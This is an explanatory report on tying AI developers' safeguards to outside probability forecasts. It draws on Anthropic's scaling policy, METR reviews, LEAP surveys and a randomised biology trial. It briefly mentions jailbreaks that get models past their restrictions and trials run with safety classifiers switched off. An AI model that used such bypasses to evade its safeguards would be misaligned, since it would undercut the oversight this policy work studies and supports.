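# Independent Forecasters and Expert Panels as Triggers for AI Safeguards

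## Safeguard triggers and the outsiders who could forecast them

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities it watches for in its models and the safeguards they require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them.

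AI developers usually decide for themselves when a model is close enough to a dangerous capability to need stronger safeguards. They could instead base part of that decision on probability forecasts from outsiders: superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts), panels of domain experts, prediction markets, or AI forecasting systems. If the forecast probability rose above an agreed level, the developer would have to act, much as a hurricane forecast can trigger an evacuation before the storm arrives.

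### If-then commitments

Anthropic (2026) describes its framework as based on conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model reaches a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer should apply a corresponding set of safeguards. For example, if a model knows enough biology to help create dangerous weapons, the developer should strengthen protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic wrote the rules in advance because it expected new risks to emerge quickly and wanted its staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model.

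The current wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is more exact. The threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons is a system that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it with catastrophic potential. The matching safeguards include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous content), access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the screening, rewards for people who find ways around it, and tighter security. Anthropic first activated these safeguards in May 2025.

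The commitments are voluntary, and their strength has changed over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the measures were not ready. Anthropic withdrew that implied promise in February 2026, arguing that a developer who paused alone would fall behind less careful ones, and moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Better forecasting does not strengthen a weak commitment. If a developer has promised little, or can rewrite its promise once the trigger is met, an independent forecaster can at most show that the developer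 is backing away from safeguards.

### Observed and forecast capabilities

A safeguard trigger is the condition that puts a stated safeguard into effect. When the trigger is an observed capability, the developer tests a model that already exists. For example, the developer might give a new model to people without laboratory training and set them tasks involved in making a pathogen. If they get much further than a similar group with only the internet, the model has reached the threshold, and the developer must turn on its filters against biological misuse before release.

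A forecast trigger depends on a predicted probability instead. Suppose the developer has agreed to start building those filters once outside forecasters see at least a 20% chance that one of its models will give novices that much help within a year. If they forecast 25%, the developer starts work on the filters, even though no existing model can give such help.

Observation is the firmer basis for triggering safeguards where a quick and decisive test exists, but Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that such tests are scarce. By February 2026, its models passed most of the quick and easy tests it could run, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to establish that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive trial in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological materials. The results were still ambiguous, especially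 because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

Work on some safeguards also has to start long before they are needed. A RAND report cited by Anthropic found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers is not currently possible. A developer that waits to observe the capability that calls for such security will not have it in time. Capability tests are also not enough to measure risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. A test result gives neither, so somebody has to estimate them, in a field that the paper describes as lacking a stable scientific consensus.

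Anthropic's framework already uses forecasts. Its early method included a sixfold buffer between its models and a threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced the buffer with informal estimates of what further scaling and research would add, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to set a precise margin. The clearest example is the current policy's threshold for automated AI research and development. Anthropic will treat it as reached if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It will also do so should it "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubled pace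 would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had determined this threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The November 10 decision is a rudimentary forecast trigger. In the filing, Anthropic gave no probability and did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or by when, so nobody will be able to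 score the forecast.

### Why it matters who makes the forecast

Anthropic made that forecast itself. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the framework, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and release.

Developers know the most, which is a sound reason to leave the decision with them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent part of 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to extensive non-public data. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative before METR published its findings, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers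 move faster. Zinner notes that the material METR could not share included forecasts of how future models would perform. A forecaster who works only from public documents therefore has much less information than the developer.

The developer also bears the cost of the safeguard. A company that holds back a finished product gives up sales. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on November 30, 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had an incentive under its older policy not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause. This was one of the company's own reasons for rewriting the policy.

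Such an incentive can have the most influence when the evidence is close to the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI progress at the company had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed in mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical of the company's February report, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Informed people can disagree about evidence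 like this, and whether the safeguard is triggered then depends on who is assigned to judge it.

Anthropic's declaration in November is some evidence against the simplest form of the worry, since a company determined to avoid burdens would have been unlikely to volunteer it. But by then, declaring required less of the company. Under the revised policy, the threshold mainly requires security research, comprehensive logging, alignment assessments and published reports. It requires a delay only in certain competitive situations, for instance when Anthropic has a clear lead. The declaration is therefore weak evidence of how the company would judge a threshold that was sure to stop a release.

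One remedy is to let outsiders check the developer's reasoning. Anthropic's policy requires external review in some circumstances, and its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators with employee-like access. An outside forecaster instead produces a separate number, which the parties can write into a rule beforehand and compare with events later.

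### Four sources of outside forecasts

Superforecasters are the people who do best in forecasting tournaments, where organisers score thousands of predictions on politics, economics and other subjects. They receive a precisely worded question with a deadline and gather public evidence, often discussing it with one another. Each gives a probability, usually with written reasons, and can revise it as news comes in.

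An expert panel consists of specialists, such as virologists for a question about pathogens or security engineers for one about cyberattacks. The organisers give them questions, and often the same evidence, through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. In a Delphi study, one common form of elicitation, participants see one another's estimates and reasons and revise their own over several rounds. The panel produces numerical estimates, with ranges that show how unsure the experts are and an account of why they disagree.

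Traders in a prediction market use what they know to buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. Written resolution criteria define what counts as the event. If a contract trades at 25 cents, observers read the price as a probability of roughly 25%. The price can change at any hour, but it comes with no explanation of the traders' reasoning.

An AI forecasting system is usually a language model with tools for searching news and data. The operator enters a question, and the model retrieves material, reasons about it, and produces a probability with a written rationale. The operator may average the estimates from many runs. The process takes minutes and is cheap enough to repeat daily for hundreds of questions.

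### Reading and scoring a probability

A single outcome can neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 25%, so evaluators look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about ten of every hundred events given a 10% chance should happen. Calibration is not enough by itself. Someone who knows that a certain kind of accident happens in one year out of ten could forecast 10% every January and be perfectly calibrated without ever warning of a bad year.

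Many studies combine a group's probabilities by taking the median, the middle value when the answers are ranked. If five forecasters answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the median is 10% and the average is about 25%. If the last forecaster's answer drops to 21%, the average falls below 12% but the median doesn't change. One eccentric or dishonest participant therefore can't easily shift the median, but a lone expert with good reason for alarm also has little effect on it, which is a drawback in a warning system.

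The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that a model will give novices serious help with a pathogen within the year, and another gives 25%. If the event occurs, the first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. If it does not occur, the first scores better, with 0.01 against 0.06. With a trigger set at 20%, only the second forecast would lead the developer to prepare.

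Scoring forecasts by squared error rewards honest reporting. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters do best to report what they believe. Differences in skill, however, can take many questions to detect. If the true chance were 25% on every question, a forecaster who always said 10% would score only 0.0225 worse on average than one who always said 25%. It would take about 130 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling skill from luck. There are not that many questions about catastrophic misuse of AI with known answers.

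A safeguard can reasonably depend on an outside source only if the source meets three conditions. It must be accurate on AI in particular, because a good record on elections or exchange rates may not carry over to a technology that changes within months. It must have the relevant information, much of which is inside the companies. Its forecasts must also stay reliable when people could gain from manipulating them, since the developer, its rivals and anyone trading on the outcome have a reason to influence a forecast that can delay a product.

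## How a forecast becomes a trigger

A forecast becomes a safeguard trigger only if a developer or regulator decides beforehand who the forecasters will be, what they will predict and by when, how to combine their answers, what level is high enough, and what must happen once the forecast reaches that level. Each of these choices can change whether the safeguard comes into force, even if the forecasters' beliefs about AI stay the same.

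### From a question to an obligation

In the earlier example, a developer starts building biological misuse filters when forecasters put the chance of serious help to novices at 20%. The developer needs to define "serious help" so that others can check whether it has occurred. It could use a trial result, for instance that novices with the model complete a set of laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices with only the internet. If nobody runs the trial, the forecasts can never be scored, and a developer that expects an unwelcome result has a reason to put it off. The rule therefore needs to name who will run the trial, who will pay for it and who will judge the result. Even platforms that employ people to write forecasting questions often have to annul some or settle disputes over what counts.

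The question also needs to state its conditions. A model's usual refusals may make it of little use to a novice until someone finds a way around them, so forecasters need to know whether the trial will use the model with its protections on or off. Conditions also affect how to read the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Assuming that such an event happens, experts put the chance that it comes by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 31% chance of such an event by 2035, but someone who overlooked the assumption would think the chance was 50%. If the trigger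 were set at 40%, that mistake would put the safeguard into effect.

The horizon should be at least as long as the safeguard takes to build. If the filters need nine months of work, a forecast about the next six months will come too late. A rolling horizon, such as "within the next twelve months", also helps, because forecasts for a fixed date tend to fall as the date approaches. Suppose a capability has a steady 20% chance of arriving in any year. At the start of 2027, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 is 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If 2027 passes without it, the chance for the same deadline drops to 20%, even though the capability is as likely as before to arrive in the coming year. A developer with a 30% trigger would then no longer have to act.

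The answer format can matter even more, particularly for rare events. When researchers asked survey respondents for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% if they asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million if they asked for odds of the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. A rule based on forecasts of catastrophe therefore has to specify the answer format as well as the probability that triggers the safeguard.

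The rule should also include criteria for selecting the panel. Many specialists have already published their views on AI risk, so a developer that could choose the panel later could largely determine its forecast. For a study of biological risk, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a biological engineering consortium, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. It invited superforecasters based on their results in geopolitical tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet laboratory work, and the rest in only one of the two.

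Besides choosing between a median and an average, whoever combines the answers has to decide whose forecasts count and how to treat uncertainty. The groups may disagree. The median superforecaster gave the harm event a 70% chance by 2050 and the median member of the public gave it 35%, so whether a 50% trigger was met would depend on whose forecast counted. A panel may also be very unsure. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts considered whether a project led by the US government would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Their central forecast was 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. A developer with a 20% trigger would have to act if the rule used the central forecast, but not if it required the whole interval to lie above 20%. A very cautious regulator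 might use the top of the interval and act even with a trigger set at 60%.

Finally, the developer compares the result with the agreed level and acts. A useful rule specifies the safeguard, the person responsible, the deadline, and how long the obligation lasts if a later forecast falls back below the level. A vague duty, such as to "consider further measures", would still leave the developer to decide what to do. The duties can also grow with the probability. At 10% the developer might have to commission a laboratory trial, so a false alarm at that level would cost only the price of the trial. At 20% it might have to begin building the filters. It would hold back a release only if the trial showed that the capability had arrived.

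### What to ask the panel

A panel can estimate when a capability will arrive, how likely harm is if it does, or how far a safeguard would reduce that harm. A simple formula joins the first two estimates:

R = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀

Here p is the probability that an AI model reaches the capability within the chosen period. The probability of the harm in that period is r₁ if a model reaches the capability, r₀ if none does, and R overall. The difference r₁ − r₀ is how much the capability raises the probability of the harm. If people could do the same damage without the capability, r₁ and r₀ are equal and p has no effect on R.

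LEAP's figures can illustrate the calculation. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If these are r₀ and r₁, and the chance of rapid progress, p, is 25%, then R = 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08% = 0.31%. Raising p to 50% would raise R to 0.54%. This example is simplified, because AI progress could also fall between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios. A full calculation would include a term for each possibility, with probabilities that sum to 1.

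The panel has to supply p itself, not a similar-looking number. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an item that asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist could be certain that most colleagues would call progress moderate and that a quarter would call it rapid. That panelist would answer 25% while believing there was no chance that the majority would judge progress rapid. Putting 25% into the formula as p would then overstate the risk.

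The result also depends on whether the organisers combine the panelists' answers before or after multiplying. Suppose three panelists agree that r₀ is practically zero. The first gives a 2% chance of the capability and a 50% chance of harm if it arrives, for a risk of 1%. The second gives 30% and 1%, for a risk of 0.3%. The third gives 90% and 10%, for a risk of 9%. The median of their three risks is 1%. If the organisers instead take the median of each answer and then multiply, they get 30% × 10% = 3%, which matches no panelist's estimate. A trigger set at 2% would be met only under the second method. It is usually better to calculate each panelist's overall risk first, because this keeps together estimates that belong to the same view of the world.

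To judge whether a safeguard is worth having, the panel must estimate s as well as p and r₁, where s is the fraction by which the safeguard would cut the probability of harm if the capability arrived. The safeguard then lowers the overall probability of harm by p·s·r₁. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute has written that forecasts of policies' effects, such as how much different safeguards would reduce cyber risk, are often the most helpful to decision-makers. They are also hard to obtain, partly because a forecast of harm in a world with a safeguard does not always isolate the safeguard's effect.

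With s in hand, a regulator can work out where to set the trigger. If the harm would cost H and the safeguard costs C, the safeguard is worth its price when p·s·r₁·H is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C / (s·r₁·H)

Suppose the harm would cost $100 billion, has a 2% chance of happening if the capability arrives, and would be half as likely with the safeguard. If the capability arrives, the safeguard then reduces the expected harm by $1 billion. A $50 million safeguard is worth having once p, the forecast probability that the capability will arrive, passes 5%, and a $300 million safeguard once p passes 30%. This is a reason to begin cheap preparations at a lower forecast probability than expensive restrictions.

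The calculation is sensitive to the assumed chance of harm. If that chance were 0.2% instead of 2%, the trigger for the $50 million safeguard would rise from 5% to 50%. A rule that mentions only the capability still depends on this assumption. Capability forecasts can resolve within months, but catastrophes are so rare that a forecast of a 2% risk may never be meaningfully tested. The effect of a safeguard is even harder to verify, because nobody can observe the same year both with and without it. A forecast trigger is therefore easiest to defend when the forecasters predict a capability and the developer or regulator sets the trigger level openly, stating its own assumptions about harm and cost.

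### How wording decides the outcome

In a survey from May 19 to June 10, 2026, LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected it early noted that Anthropic had already chosen to withhold its Mythos model, and that the EU would gain new powers under the AI Act in August 2026. Those who expected it later thought that voluntary restraint would replace state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

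On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and offered Mythos 5, a version without the same safeguards, to trusted organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The company could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. The department withdrew the order on June 30.

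The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this did not count, because the question concerned the initial release and the models were already out. That is correct on the wording, though this looks very much like the event in the question. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and if the department had sent the same letter a week earlier, it would probably have counted. That difference in timing has little to do with how dangerous the model was or how severely the government acted.

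A different ambiguity arose within two weeks, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, and the limits ended in July after further government testing. The government had compelled Anthropic to restrict models that were already public, but it did not compel OpenAI. The GPT-5.6 case meets LEAP's wording if a request that a company accepts counts as a government restriction. The institute said it would monitor the case.

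The question *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, on the prediction platform Manifold, uses different criteria. It covers models before and after release, but only if a government body legally requires the restriction, and only for those two companies. An order like the one to Anthropic would count if OpenAI or xAI received it, but a request without legal force would not. Traders put the chance at 40% before the end of 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with LEAP's 50% by 2030, because the two forecasts concern different events and periods.

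Someone also has to be able to check the facts. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the US government had not made its June order public, so outsiders relied largely on Anthropic's description. If a trigger depends on documents that only the company and the government hold, one of the two must agree in advance to show them to whoever judges the outcome.

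If a regulator had used LEAP's question to decide when developers must prepare for government controls, the question's wording would have affected when they had to act. A narrow event can never be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so a 50% trigger on "initial public release" is harder to meet than one on "any restriction of access". The wording also affects forecasters' track records. A forecaster who foresaw that the government would shut down a leading model in June would get no credit for it, and could look overconfident beside a colleague who expected no intervention for years. The remedy is to test the criteria on awkward cases before anyone forecasts, such as a model recalled after three days or a company that yields to an informal request, and to write down how each would resolve.

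### Outside forecasts in real decisions

No developer or regulator appears to have publicly bound itself to apply a safeguard when outside forecasts pass a set level. Decision-makers have used such forecasts as advice.

In an early example, OpenAI consulted forecasters before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The company worried that the release would speed up the race between AI developers and lead them to lower their safety standards. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on risks and tests that accompanied the model, OpenAI recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes in the timing, publicity and commercial form of the launch would affect concrete indicators of this acceleration. They expected that a further six months' delay would reduce it, as would a quieter publicity strategy than GPT-3's. Safeguard decisions most need forecasts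 like these, which predict the effects of a precaution. But OpenAI had not said what it would do if the forecasters favoured delay, and it called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental. It had already spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly because of the same worry, so it is difficult to tell how much the forecasters added.

The system card also quotes a commitment from OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, that comes closer to a forecast trigger. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It wrote that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The commitment includes a probability, a time horizon and an action that would be a sacrifice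 for OpenAI. But OpenAI did not define success in a way an outsider could apply, or specify whose estimate counts. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it would have helped decide whether the condition applied.

The Forecasting Research Institute says its work has informed frontier AI companies' decisions on their safety frameworks, often called scaling policies, and that it has advised senior American national security officials. This work has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them. The institute says confidentiality prevents it from sharing most of the details. That is plausible for this kind of work, but outsiders cannot see which decisions a forecast changed, or whether a company ever ignored a forecast because it was inconvenient. They could see both if the trigger were written into a public framework.

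Forecasts are part of official AI guidance in Europe. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts adherence to it as a way of showing compliance. Providers that sign must define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards they would need at each one. Under Measure 1.1, they must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, these estimates can be ranges of dates or probability distributions, and they "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". Providers must justify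 their estimates and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Measure 3.1 covers the background information that a provider gathers about a risk. The suitable methods it lists include forecasts of general trends, such as computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and interviews or panels with experts. A provider could therefore comply by commissioning a panel of superforecasters and virologists, or by relying on its own staff and a literature review. Measure 1.1 also requires providers to say whether input from outside actors, including governments, influences their decision to go ahead with a model and, if so, by what process, but a provider may answer that it does not.

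The timeline estimates do not trigger any safeguard. A provider's duties stay the same until it reaches the next tier, whether it expects that to take four months or three years. The estimates do give the regulator, the EU's AI Office, dated predictions to compare with events. If a company repeatedly reached new tiers much earlier than it had forecast, the office would have grounds to question its planning. But the office may not be well placed to notice. When the code came out in July 2025, the chairs who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the office had the job of following the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

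The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the code's signatories. At the taskforce's March 2026 meeting, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a presentation, and participants discussed having providers submit forecasts twice a year, to be pooled without company names. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary of the July meeting, does not mention the idea. Under safety, it lists the monitoring of models after release and the clauses that let a developer go further when a competitor has released something unsafe.

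Such a pool would consist of developers' forecasts, and outsiders would at most collect them. It would draw on the companies' inside knowledge, and anonymity might encourage them to be frank, but they would still share an interest in avoiding expensive safeguards. If five companies each believed that the chance of reaching a dangerous capability within a year was 25%, but each reported 15%, the median would be 15% and a 20% trigger would not be met. Pooling corrects for errors that differ between companies, but they would all share this one. Anonymity would also prevent anyone from working out afterwards which companies had forecast badly. A separate panel of outsiders answering the same questions on the same dates would at least show whether the industry was consistently less worried than people without a commercial interest.

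## Panels of experts and superforecasters on biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two surveys in which experts and superforecasters estimated how much AI could raise the risk of a major epidemic. The surveys produced the kinds of numbers a forecast trigger requires, and researchers could compare some of the forecasts with real results within months. Most participants expected AI to match expert virologists on a difficult test years later than it did, and most expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory far more than it did in a trial.

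### Epidemic risk with and without AI

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts came partly from workshops on AI and biosecurity, and more than three-quarters had a doctorate.

People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may worry about the subject more than other biologists do. But *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a forum post that compares such surveys, describes this sample as far less biased than that of an earlier survey. The earlier survey had few participants, who had not finished their education and were already concerned about existential risks.

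The researchers asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and the median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then described thirteen capabilities and asked what the probability would be if AI had demonstrated each one in the first quarter of 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

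TIME's headline on the study said that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, but the conditional forecast does not necessarily imply that much causation. A participant who expected AI to match top virologists only in the 2030s would take a success in early 2026 as a sign that AI in general was advancing much faster than expected. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may therefore reflect other abilities that such rapid progress would bring by 2028.

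To measure the value of safeguards, the researchers asked participants to assume that AI had enabled a certain share of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. If the share was 50%, the median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.25%. The estimate dropped to 0.4% on the further assumptions that the most capable models had to remain proprietary, with protections against jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions), and that major economies required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The fraction by which these safeguards would reduce the risk, s in the earlier notation, is 1 − 0.4/1.25, or 68%.

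That 68% applies to the measures combined. A developer can keep its model's weights private and block jailbreaks, but only a government can require DNA companies to screen their orders, and TIME noted that no law required this when the study came out. A developer that used the 68% figure to decide when its own protections were justified would probably overestimate what they could achieve alone.

The median risk estimate was slightly lower if half of all non-experts could make influenza virus (1.25%) than if a model did well on a test (1.5%), even though the first scenario sounds more dangerous. With only 46 people answering, the gap could easily be noise. But the experts seem to have treated a high test score as roughly equivalent to many people having the practical ability.

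### A test result that came years early

TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Most participants thought AI would not reach the VCT result until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, more than five years earlier than most participants had forecast.

The participants did not know that one of the study's co-authors, Seth Donoughe of the pandemic prevention nonprofit SecureBio, was already testing AI systems for this ability. They also had no firm figure for how well the best virologists would do, because Williams and colleagues compared AI with the virologists only after the survey had shown how much the result would matter. Participants had to guess that figure as well as how fast AI would improve, and some may have overrated the virologists.

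The error probably extended beyond the VCT. Most experts thought AI would likely gain the surveyed capabilities between 2030 and 2040. By July 2025, the institute thought AI had likely already reached another of them, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. A developer that planned to start building safeguards a year before the panel's expected date would have started around 2030 at the earliest.

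The institute planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their risk estimates had risen as they had predicted, but it does not appear to have published any results. A later survey of a different panel, discussed below, provides indirect evidence.

### Forecasting a laboratory trial

A model can answer an expert's questions well without being much use to a beginner. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether AI helps beginners in practice in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human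 guidance on laboratory tasks that model the process of reconstructing a virus.

The novices in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. These included o3, which had matched the top team of virologists.

Active Site also wanted forecasts of the trial's outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known, and reported the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

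| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. In the trial, 5 of the 76 people with only the internet completed the tasks, as did 4 of the 77 with AI. If the median forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded.

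Superforecasters came closest to the results, but the evidence that they were better than the experts is weak. Parry and colleagues calculated p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 for forecasts of the AI group's success and 0.179 for forecasts of the internet-only group's. Comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave 0.239 and 0.727. The researchers also drew repeated random samples from the answers, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of them. This gives moderate support for the order, but the forecasts were about a single trial.

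The superforecasters were more accurate mostly because they expected novices to struggle with or without AI. Their median forecasts for the two conditions were 8 percentage points apart, and the virologists' were 10 points apart. In the trial, the group with AI did 1.4 points worse than the group without it. The difference between medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but it suggests that both panels made a similar error about the effect of AI, and that effect is what matters most for a safeguard trigger.

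The trial cannot rule out that AI was a real help. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts imply a ratio of 27/12, or 2.25, which falls inside that interval. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the forecast that about a quarter of the AI group would succeed, but only weak evidence against the forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate.

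The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were in, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A rule that counts only complete success would miss progress on intermediate steps, and someone outside a trial may have more than eight weeks to finish.

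A trial like this could decide whether a safeguard comes into force, so it also matters who runs it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by AI developers, helped pay for this one. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and consulted their funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. These measures would have made it hard for a developer to influence the result.

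### How the trial changed estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. If a regulator had set a trigger at 1%, the median would have been far too low to require action, but a rule based on the most worried quarter of the panel would have required it.

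This 0.3% matches the baseline from the earlier survey, although experts in that survey had put the risk at 1.5% if AI reached the VCT result, which o3 had done months before. The two panels had different members and answered slightly different questions. Some forecasters may not have known about the VCT result, and others may have accounted for new safeguards, such as those Anthropic had activated in May 2025. Even so, the comparison shows a problem with building triggers on conditional forecasts, because one panel may say that an event would multiply the risk by five and a similar panel may still give the old figure after the event has happened.

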